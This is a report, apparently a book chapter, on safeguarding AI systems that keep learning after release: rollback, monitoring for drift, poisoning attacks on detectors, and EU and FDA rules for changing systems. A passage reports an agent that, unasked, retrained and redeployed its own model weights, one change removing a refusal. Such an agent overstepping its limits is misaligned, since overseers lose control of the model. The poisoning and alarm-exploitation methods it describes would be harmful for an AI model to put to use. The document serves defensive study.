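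Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that brings systems with different histories closer together, much as the bakery's sales predictions approached 20 when its customers reacted only moderately to full shelves. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause learning automatically when the monitor's predictions become unreliable. These options all limit how far the system can adapt to an individual user. The researchers have not built such a sandbox for a general-purpose model, so its value is still uncertain.

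Full tests after every update are impractical when a system learns separately for each user. An operator with a million personal versions could instead test a random sample of them and limit how far any version can move from the reference version. A sample of 1,000 would probably reveal a fault that affects 1 per cent of users but would probably miss one that an attacker caused in a single account.

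### Rolling back

When an update turns out to be harmful, the quickest repair is usually to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The saved copy has to cover everything that affects the system's behaviour, including its weights, memory store, instructions, tools and filters. If the operator restores the old weights but keeps a poisoned memory store, users get a combination that nobody has tested. Staff should practise the whole process before they need it. They should also keep several versions, because the most recent one may already contain the fault.

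Rolling back also discards useful learning. If an attacker poisoned update 30 and staff noticed after update 50, restoring version 29 would remove both the poison and the 20 legitimate updates that followed. It may bring back faults those updates had fixed, and it does not repair other systems that have trained on the poisoned model's answers.

Removing only the bad lesson would be better, but later updates depend on it. Suppose a system has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new example. A false example of 10 takes it to 5, and two correct examples of 0 bring it down to 2.5 and then 1.25. Without the false example, the weight would have stayed at 0, so the right correction is to subtract 1.25. Subtracting the original step of 5 would leave the weight at −3.75, further from 0 than before.

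In a model with billions of weights, the effect of one example on all later updates is too complicated to calculate this way. The Oxford initiative compares removing that effect to brain surgery and notes that nobody knows how to do it reliably. The dependable method is to restore the last version from before the bad example and repeat the later updates without it, which requires a complete log of the training data. Even this may not work well if the system influences its own data, because users supplied the later examples while dealing with the faulty version. A training method like Cursor's, which works properly only on the current version's actions, can't simply reuse records of the faulty version's actions.

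To avoid some of these problems, Abbas and colleagues recommend putting new information into a memory store first. Only what proves stable then goes into the weights, through less frequent and more thoroughly tested updates. This lets the system learn a customer's new address at once without changing the model that everybody shares.

### Who may start an update

All these controls assume that a person or an approved process decides when the model changes. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent had made that decision by itself during an experiment. The same model ran both the agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate ordinary requests into an invented database language called kelp, but at first it got every test query wrong.

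Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. The instructions did not mention training, but the agent had access to the model's weights and training tools and could deploy a new version. It concluded that the model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the fine-tuned version. The new version then ran both the application and all future copies of the agent.

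Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular deliberately gave the agent everything it needed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary companies, but it shows that an operator may believe its model is frozen while an agent has the means to change it.

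The repair could have widespread side effects. Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the model.

An engineer's job can include both training models and deploying software, so an agent may have permission to do each even though nobody has approved the combination. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how someone evaluates and approves the result. An agent could have permission to diagnose a fault and propose a training run, but not to replace the live weights. It should also be unable to change the reference version, the saved copies or the training log. Nor should it be able to read the hidden tests, because it could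 then train the candidate to pass them. A person outside the maintenance task can then compare the candidate with the reference version and decide whether to release it.

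## Monitoring for drift and telling accident from attack

Even careful release tests cover only what the operator expects. Once the system is in use, the operator has to notice when its behaviour or surroundings change, and then find out whether somebody caused the change on purpose.

### What to watch

Changes in inputs often give the earliest warning. A jump in messages from new accounts, or in requests about a subject that used to be rare, may show up days before the system's answers change. The operator can also track outputs, including how often the system refuses a request, approves it or passes it to a person. By tracking how often its Composer model made edits, Cursor caught the model asking needless questions. The operator also needs to count feedback by account and by subject.

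Severe errors need to be counted separately after deployment, as they do in testing. Abbas and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the probability of each kind of severe failure that holds regardless of gains elsewhere.

If the system learns by changing its weights, the operator should also log the size and direction of every update. With many weights, updates in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, so after 100 updates of length 1, the weights are only about 10 from where they started (the square root of 100). If every update also includes a pull of 0.2 in one fixed direction, each becomes only about 2 per cent longer, too little to notice in a log of sizes alone. But the pulls add up to 20, and the weights end up about 22 from the start. A steady direction doesn't prove an attack, since the weights also move steadily when a system is adapting to a real change.

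### Errors that surface late or never

The error rate is the most direct measure of trouble, but operators often learn it late. A cardholder may report a stolen card weeks after a fraud detector approved the thief's payment. Operators never learn of some errors. If the detector blocks an honest payment, the customer may just use another card.

Staff can find some errors by checking a random sample of decisions every day. This works when an expert can judge a decision immediately, as with spam, but not when the outcome is still unknown, as with whether a borrower will repay a loan. In those cases the operator has to wait, and should record each error under the date of the decision. Otherwise a batch of late reports will look like a sudden failure.

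### A cumulative-sum alarm

A simple limit on the daily error rate makes a poor alarm. If the limit is low, every bad day sets it off, and if it is high, a moderate rise can last for months unnoticed. A cumulative-sum alarm, often called CUSUM, adds up the excess over many days:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the error rate on day t, μ is the normal rate, and k is a small allowance for harmless variation. S starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't fall below 0, a long run of good days can't offset later errors and hide a problem.

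If the normal error rate is 5 per cent, k is 0.5 points and the threshold h is 5 points, a jump in errors to 8 per cent adds 8 − 5 − 0.5 = 2.5 points to S each day. S reaches 2.5 on the first day and 5 on the second, which equals the threshold but does not exceed it. The alarm sounds on the third day, when S reaches 7.5.

| New error rate | Added to S each day | Alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.5 points | Day 3 |
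| 6% | 0.5 points | Day 11 |
| 5.6% | 0.1 points | Day 51 |
| 5.4% | None (S stays at 0) | Never |

At an error rate of 5.4 per cent, the system makes 8 per cent more mistakes than usual, and the alarm does not go off however long this lasts. An attacker who knows k can aim for a rise this small. Lowering k to 0.2 would catch the rise on day 26 but would also cause more false alarms.

The example leaves out noise. If staff check 1,000 decisions a day and the true error rate is 5 per cent, the daily figure will usually fall between about 4.3 and 5.7 per cent. A standard approximation suggests that false alarms would then be very rare, and that if the true rate were 5.4 per cent, chance variation would set off the alarm after five or six months on average. With 100 checks a day, the figures vary far more, and the same settings would produce a false alarm about every three weeks. The operator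 should therefore measure the variation on ordinary days before choosing k and h.

Other detectors, such as ADWIN (adaptive windowing), don't need a preset normal rate, which helps when nobody knows that rate in advance. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part at many possible dividing points. When the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. It then treats the new level as normal, so an operator who ignores one warning may not get another. By contrast, a cumulative sum with a fixed μ keeps raising alarms while the problem lasts, unless someone resets μ to match recent results.

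### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Attackers can exploit any detector that learns what is normal from recent data. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues showed this in *ANTIDOTE* (2009) with a detector for unusual traffic volumes on Abilene, the backbone of the Internet2 research network. The data recorded traffic on 54 links every five minutes.

The detector used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. Four of these patterns captured most of the variation in Abilene's traffic. Let y be the latest measurements minus their average, and let the columns of V be the four patterns. The part of y that the patterns can't explain is

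y − VVᵀy

and the detector raised an alarm when the squared length of this part exceeded a limit. In earlier uses of the method, operators had retrained the detector regularly, for example every week, because normal traffic changes.

Suppose an attack adds 10 units of traffic at right angles to all four patterns, so the unexplained part has a squared length of 100. If poisoning turns one pattern until it lies 30 degrees from the attack, the unexplained part shrinks to 10 × sin 30° = 5, with a squared length of 25. The attack would exceed a limit of 50 before the poisoning but not afterwards.

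The attacker in the study controlled one entry point to the network and wanted to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim, across it unnoticed. For a week beforehand, the attacker added junk traffic along the planned route, adding the most when the entry link was already busy. This made traffic on the route vary more, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

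Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of attacks. After an attacker had sent junk traffic for a week, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent. An attacker who failed in one five-minute interval could also try again in the next.

A slower version of the attack also worked, with less junk at a time. The attacker started with a little and added more each week. Before each retraining, the detector discarded any traffic it had flagged as unusual, but on the slower schedules it flagged only about 5 per cent of the junk. The rest went into the training data and made the next, larger batch look ordinary. When average traffic on the links grew by 5 per cent a week, the detector missed half of all attacks after three weeks. Reaching that miss rate in one week took a rise of about 18 per cent. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) review this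 work in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and warn that repeated retraining can turn a weak attack into a much stronger one.

Comparing against a fixed reference reveals slow poisoning, just as it reveals small losses over many updates. If traffic grew 5 per cent a week for ten weeks, it would end 63 per cent above the starting week but only 5 per cent above the previous week.

The one-week experiments used real traffic with simulated attacks, but the experiments on slow attacks used artificial weeks modelled on one real week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week. They note that a learner has trouble telling harmless drift from poisoning, so a changing network would probably hide an attack better than their artificial one did.

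Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had already reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that tracking more patterns did not help. The original method looks for directions with a high variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Antidote, the detector they proposed in 2009, instead measures variation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 44 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. Antidote also sets its alarm limit from medians.

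Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning had little effect on Antidote, and that without poisoning it did about as well as the original. Its protection depends on most of the data being unaltered, because an attacker who can alter more than half of the measurements can also move a median.

### Filters that lose their footing

Monitoring can also fail because the monitor depends on the system it watches. Some safety filters classify an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text, rather than the text itself. If the model's weights change, the same text produces different numbers, and a filter trained on the old ones may no longer work.

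Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested such filters on 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, then left it unchanged while adding increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. At first, the classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 85 to 90 per cent of the time. As the noise increased, this soon fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

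The classifier's confidence hardly showed the failure. On average it fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72 per cent of the wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, and a total far from zero in either direction means high confidence. Confidence stayed high because noise pushes this total up or down at random, often leaving it far from zero on the wrong side.

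The experiment shows that confidence is a poor warning sign, but it doesn't show how often real updates break filters. The shift was simulated, and it was larger than Sahoo and colleagues say. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but by their own formula, independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6. Adding that to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper lists the size of the shifts that real updates cause as an open question.

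It still makes sense to follow their advice and retrain this kind of filter whenever the model changes, checking it each time on freshly labelled examples. For a model that updates every few hours, a filter that works on the text itself may be easier to use, because its input doesn't depend on the model's internal numbers.

### Measuring a change in dispositions

Some changes matter even though they cause few visible errors. For example, a model might become less willing to accept being stopped while its everyday answers stay just as good. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls stable tendencies, such as a willingness to be stopped, "dispositions" and proposes a way to measure them with known precision.

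The main tests cover self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on oversight, each in six wordings, and another model classified the answers. The same classifier marks both versions of the tested model, so its consistent mistakes largely cancel out when an operator compares their results.

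To control false alarms, Kaplan had every version answer all the questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The two sets differed significantly on self-interest in two of the 40 setups tested, the 5 per cent expected by chance. The smallest change the test would detect four times out of five was about 3 points for the steadiest model and 6.5 to 11 points for noisier ones. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

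Kaplan then created drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small open models on 6,000 medical answers, some of them subtly harmful. In a preliminary run with Qwen3.5-9B, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise. This hid a much larger change in self-interest, which worsened by about 18 points. Because part of a change picked out for its size may be luck, Kaplan tested self-interest again with new questions, and its score still fell by 12 points.

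Scoring each disposition separately brings back the problem of false alarms. If an operator tests 20 dispositions after each update, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per update is about 64 per cent. Repeating any positive test with new questions, as Kaplan did, removes most false alarms.

The same model could also pass or fail a test depending on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful, its self-interest score with reasoning on was 1 point below that of a version trained on correct answers, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, so a model that passed its tests could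 then behave worse. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

These results come from deliberately fine-tuning two small models, not from systems that drifted in service. The questions also look like test questions, so they could miss dispositions that a model hides when it recognises a test.

### Attack or accident?

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* describes attackers who add carefully chosen, harmless-looking samples that shift the data until a detector accepts the real attack. Operators can mistake this for ordinary change. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the two, but each can mislead.

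| Evidence | Why it suggests an attack | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts supplied most of the data behind the change | Ordinary change usually involves many people | A school or company may share an account, and attackers can buy thousands of accounts |
| The data came in a burst, perhaps just before retraining | Attackers often need to act within one training period | News and holidays cause bursts too, and slow poisoning avoids them |
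| The data all push the system the same way | Honest mistakes tend to cancel out | A real change in the world also pushes one way |
| Somebody gains | It supplies a motive | Almost any change benefits somebody, and a rival could plant clumsy evidence to get a competitor punished |

The person who gains from an attack may not use the system. Huang and colleagues give the example of a dishonest business owner who poisons a competitor's spam filter so that customers' orders never arrive.

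How strongly one sign points to an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 5 per cent of a service's alarms come from attacks, and that a few accounts dominate in 80 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of accidents. Among 1,000 alarms, 40 attacks and 95 accidents would show this sign, so an alarm that shows it has only about a 30 per cent chance of being an attack. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise this to about 77 per cent, but signs are often not independent. A loyal fan club that means no harm can produce a burst of votes from a few accounts, all for the same singer.

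The operator can test the cause more directly by retraining a copy from the reference version without the suspect data. If the drift disappears, those data probably caused it. The test doesn't reveal intent. In the simulated therapy experiment, it would have identified feedback from vulnerable users who rewarded harmful advice as the cause, although none of them was an attacker.

Intent matters less in the first hours of an incident than it does later, because operators have to stop the harm whether a filter was poisoned or broke by accident. After that, if it was an attack, they need to close the attacker's accounts and prepare for another attempt. If it was an accident, they need to change the reward, the data or the way the system learns.

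### The order of response

The operator should first stop the system from learning, because every further update makes the damage harder to trace. This means pausing live changes to the weights, scheduled retraining, and writes to shared memory. New data can still go into a separate store for later inspection.

Next, staff should switch users to the reference version, restored with its matching memory, tools and filters. If the world has changed, this version may also perform badly, so staff should score it on recent cases straight away. If it does badly on a task with serious consequences, people or a simpler system should take over that task.

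Staff should then save the logs before they are automatically deleted. They need the training data in its original order, records of which accounts supplied it and when, the settings for each update, and a copy of the faulty version. Deleting the faulty version too soon would destroy the best evidence of what it had learned.

Staff can start tracing the source of a fault with the saved versions. If the fault appeared in the last 50 updates and then persisted, they can find the first faulty version in at most six tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the first faulty one, and repeating. They can then rerun the update that produced that version, leaving out a different group of data each time, to see which group matters. Slow poisoning is harder to trace this way because no single update contains much of it, so staff may have to remove an account's contributions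 from many weeks at once.

Learning should resume only after staff have fixed the cause or limited its effects. The operator can restart from the reference version, add back the data that passed inspection, and release the result to a small share of users. The alarm should keep its old value of μ unless someone has confirmed that the new error rate is acceptable.

An attacker may want learning to stop. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes could help a spammer because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a user who turns off the broken filter will see the spammer's advertisements. A spammer could also exploit a drift alarm that automatically halts learning, by sending junk that sets off the alarm, waiting for the filter to freeze, and then starting a campaign in a style absent from the filter's training data. Stopping learning when false alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, carries the same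 risk.

The operator can make this less rewarding by pausing only the affected part, such as learning from new accounts, while the filter keeps learning from staff-labelled examples. Staff should also be able to release a tested update by hand during a pause. Learning should not restart automatically after a fixed time, because an attacker could wait and then continue the poisoning.

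## Legal duties for systems that change after approval

Before an operator lets a system learn again after an incident, it has to ask whether the changed system is still the one regulators approved. Regulators normally approve a tested version, and a learning system departs from that version as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no natural boundary marks when such a system becomes a new version. Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate from an outside assessor can last four or five years, depending on the type of system. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, a system would go through about 7,000 versions in four years.

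### Loops and poisoning in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers systems that keep learning. Many of its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include biometric identification systems and the safety components of products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as it has stood since July 2026.

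Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. The word "biased" may exclude some harmful loops. In the pre-eclampsia example, the first model's predictions were right, but the treatment they prompted made the next model's data misleading. On a strict reading, the article would not cover that loop, because no biased output started it. A cautious developer would treat it as covered, since the danger to patients is the same.

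Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must be able to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoning of the training data. The article sets no limit on how much an attacker may be able to change a system's behaviour, so developers have to set and justify their own. It also doesn't cover honest users who reward a fault, as people did with GPT-4o's flattery, because they aren't attacking the system. Votes cast to mislead are harder to classify, since the voter has permission to vote but not to manipulate the system.

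*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and examines possible challenges in applying it, given recent advances in machine learning.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change counts as one only if it meets both of these conditions:

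- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A statement that "the system will improve with use" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't specify any particular change.

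Small unplanned changes are more difficult, because minor losses can add up over many updates. Regulators might find that no single update affected compliance if they judged each one separately, but they would see the whole decline if they compared the system with the one the provider first assessed. The definition refers to the initial assessment, which supports the second approach, but it doesn't explain how to treat a series of updates. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

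Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think no longer complies. Returning to the reference version could be one way to do this. The Act also requires providers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to trace slow poisoning, so a provider of a learning system has reason to keep the logs longer where privacy law allows.

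### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment left Articles 3(23), 15 and 43(4) unchanged, but its other provisions affect when those articles apply.

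The European Commission can now limit Article 15 duties for AI in regulated products where product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

The amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. The provisions the Commission must carry over include Article 15 but not Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned changes. The maker of a factory robot that learns therefore can't assume that this exemption will still apply.

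Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin must comply only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether learning counts as a change of design. A provider could argue that its design is the update rule, which stays the same while the weights change. If regulators accepted this argument, a hiring system released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to meet Article 15.

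### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers obtain approval for future changes, through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, which followed a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

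1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing each change.
3. An assessment of the effects of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. This permission does not cover other changes.

Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggested that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. But a plan covers continuous learning only as far as the manufacturer can describe the changes beforehand and test them. A manufacturer can do this for a device that adjusts one number. A device that updates millions of weights after every patient would need a test that works for changes nobody can list and runs fast enough to keep up.

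### A threshold that may move

Suppose a device scores eye scans from 0 to 100 for signs of a disease and refers every patient who scores 50 or more to a specialist. The manufacturer wants the device to adjust this threshold as it collects confirmed diagnoses. The table gives invented results for 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease.

| Threshold | Share of ill patients found | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients referred |
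|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 96% | 20 | 1,710 |
| 50 | 94% | 30 | 1,330 |
| 55 | 91% | 45 | 1,045 |
| 60 | 87% | 65 | 760 |

The plan could allow any threshold from 45 to 55. Before each change, the manufacturer would have to show, using diagnoses that did not influence the choice of threshold, that the device still finds at least 90 per cent of ill patients. If the device failed this test, the threshold would return to 50. The assessment of effects would state that, across the permitted range, the device might miss up to 25 more ill patients per 10,000 in exchange for 665 fewer unnecessary referrals.

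The test limits how fast the device can learn. If the device detects 94 per cent of the ill patients in a sample, the sample must include about 136 ill patients for the manufacturer to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of people have the disease, the manufacturer must screen about 2,700 people to find that many. At a threshold of 55, the device detects 91 per cent of ill patients, which is only 1 point above 90, so the manufacturer needs about 3,150 ill patients.

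The range also limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning the diagnoses. As long as the scores stay accurate, the worst an attacker can do is move the threshold from 50 to 55, which adds 15 missed patients per 10,000. The range has to be fixed, though. If the plan allowed the threshold to move 1 point from its latest value each month, it could reach 60 in ten months.

A limit on the threshold can't replace the test of results. Suppose a clinic buys a new scanner that lowers every score by 12 points. Even the lowest permitted threshold, 45, would then work as 57 did before, and the device would find slightly fewer than 90 per cent of ill patients. No change allowed under the plan would fix this, so doctors would have to read the scans themselves until the manufacturer got permission for a larger change. Retraining the model on the new scans would also fall outside the plan, even if the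 threshold stayed at 50.

In the EU, changes within the same range could be exempt under Article 43(4) if the manufacturer included the range in the initial assessment. Moving the threshold to 40 would be an unplanned change, but it would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance or the device's purpose.

### Modified frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is due by the time the model becomes available (Mayer Brown, 2025) and covers matters such as the model's release date, intended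 uses and kinds of output (ZwillGen).

This wording suits a developer that releases separate versions. It doesn't define how much change is substantial, and the developer of a model that updates itself during use may never deploy a modified version. A developer could also argue that none of its daily updates is substantial, even if the model is very different after a year. This matters little in practice while the leading chatbots' weights stay fixed. If that changes, a cautious developer could compare the model with the version described in its last report and publish a new report when the difference exceeds a preset limit.

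New York's RAISE Act, which was still a bill when the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* appeared, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident triggers the reporting duty even if there is no new version, so the duty should also apply when the model acquired the fault by learning. New York may not treat modified models as California does, so developers need to check the Act's final wording.

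### Do rules for fixed models still fit?

In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product and would fit models that keep learning poorly. SB 53 and parts of the AI Act cover models based on the computing power used to train them, which is a rough measure of what they can do. If a model gains abilities in use, that measure becomes less reliable and audits done before release become less useful. For example, a model might gradually learn dangerous biology from its work at a drug company.

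The AI Act's threshold takes some later growth into account because it refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations faces extra duties. If learning in use counts as training, a model that started at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and used another 10²² a day would reach the threshold after 100 days. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a tiny amount of fine-tuning.

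Some commentators would regulate AI developers rather than individual models. Wilf-Townsend doubts that this would solve the problem, because important changes could happen after a model has left the developer's control. The users making those changes would usually know much less about testing models than developers do.

Limits approved in advance address part of this criticism. The eye-scan device can change every month and remain regulated, because the approval covers a range of behaviour and a method of testing it. Wilf-Townsend himself suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change, which is close to what the FDA already does. The Oxford initiative proposes "drift bounds", which would keep a model within a measurable distance of its tested version and require new tests if it moved further.

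This answer is convincing for narrow systems with a known range of settings and a clear measure of success. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because the developer can't list everything the assistant might learn, and a small average change could hide a serious one, such as the assistant starting to help with weapons.

### A different copy for every user

The hardest case is a system with many copies, each learning from a different user. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could then be at least as many models as users. EU law generally treats units of the same product as alike. For example, in explaining which systems already on sale are exempt, the 2026 amendment treats all units of one "type and model" together as long as the design stays the same. But copies that keep learning may be identical on the day of sale and behave differently a month later.

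It is also unclear who would be responsible. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the tool in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected it.

If the tool were high-risk, Article 25 of the AI Act would make anyone who substantially modifies it the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The previous provider would no longer be the provider of the modified system, but would normally still have to supply documents and technical access. It is unclear from the article whether someone makes such a modification merely by using a system that learns. If so, an insurance agent could become responsible for a conformity assessment without knowing it. Otherwise, the provider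 may remain responsible for changes it can't see in thousands of copies.

Approval in advance helps only if somebody can check each copy of the system. Suppose every clinic's eye-scan device sets its own threshold. A clinic that screens 300 people a year finds about 15 with the disease, so collecting 136 cases to test its device would take about nine years. Pooling results from all clinics would be faster, but would test the average device and could miss one that had gone wrong.

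For a single threshold, the manufacturer can largely avoid this problem by testing both ends of the range before release. The device misses the most patients at 55 and makes the most unnecessary referrals at 45, so a copy set anywhere between them should do no worse on either measure, if the clinic's patients and scanner resemble those in the tests. With 20 adjustable settings, there would be more than a million combinations of extremes, and the worst result might come from settings between those extremes. A model with billions of weights has far too many combinations to test. For such models, regulators would have to either restrict what each copy may learn or monitor individual copies, which Wilf-Townsend warns could intrude on users' privacy.
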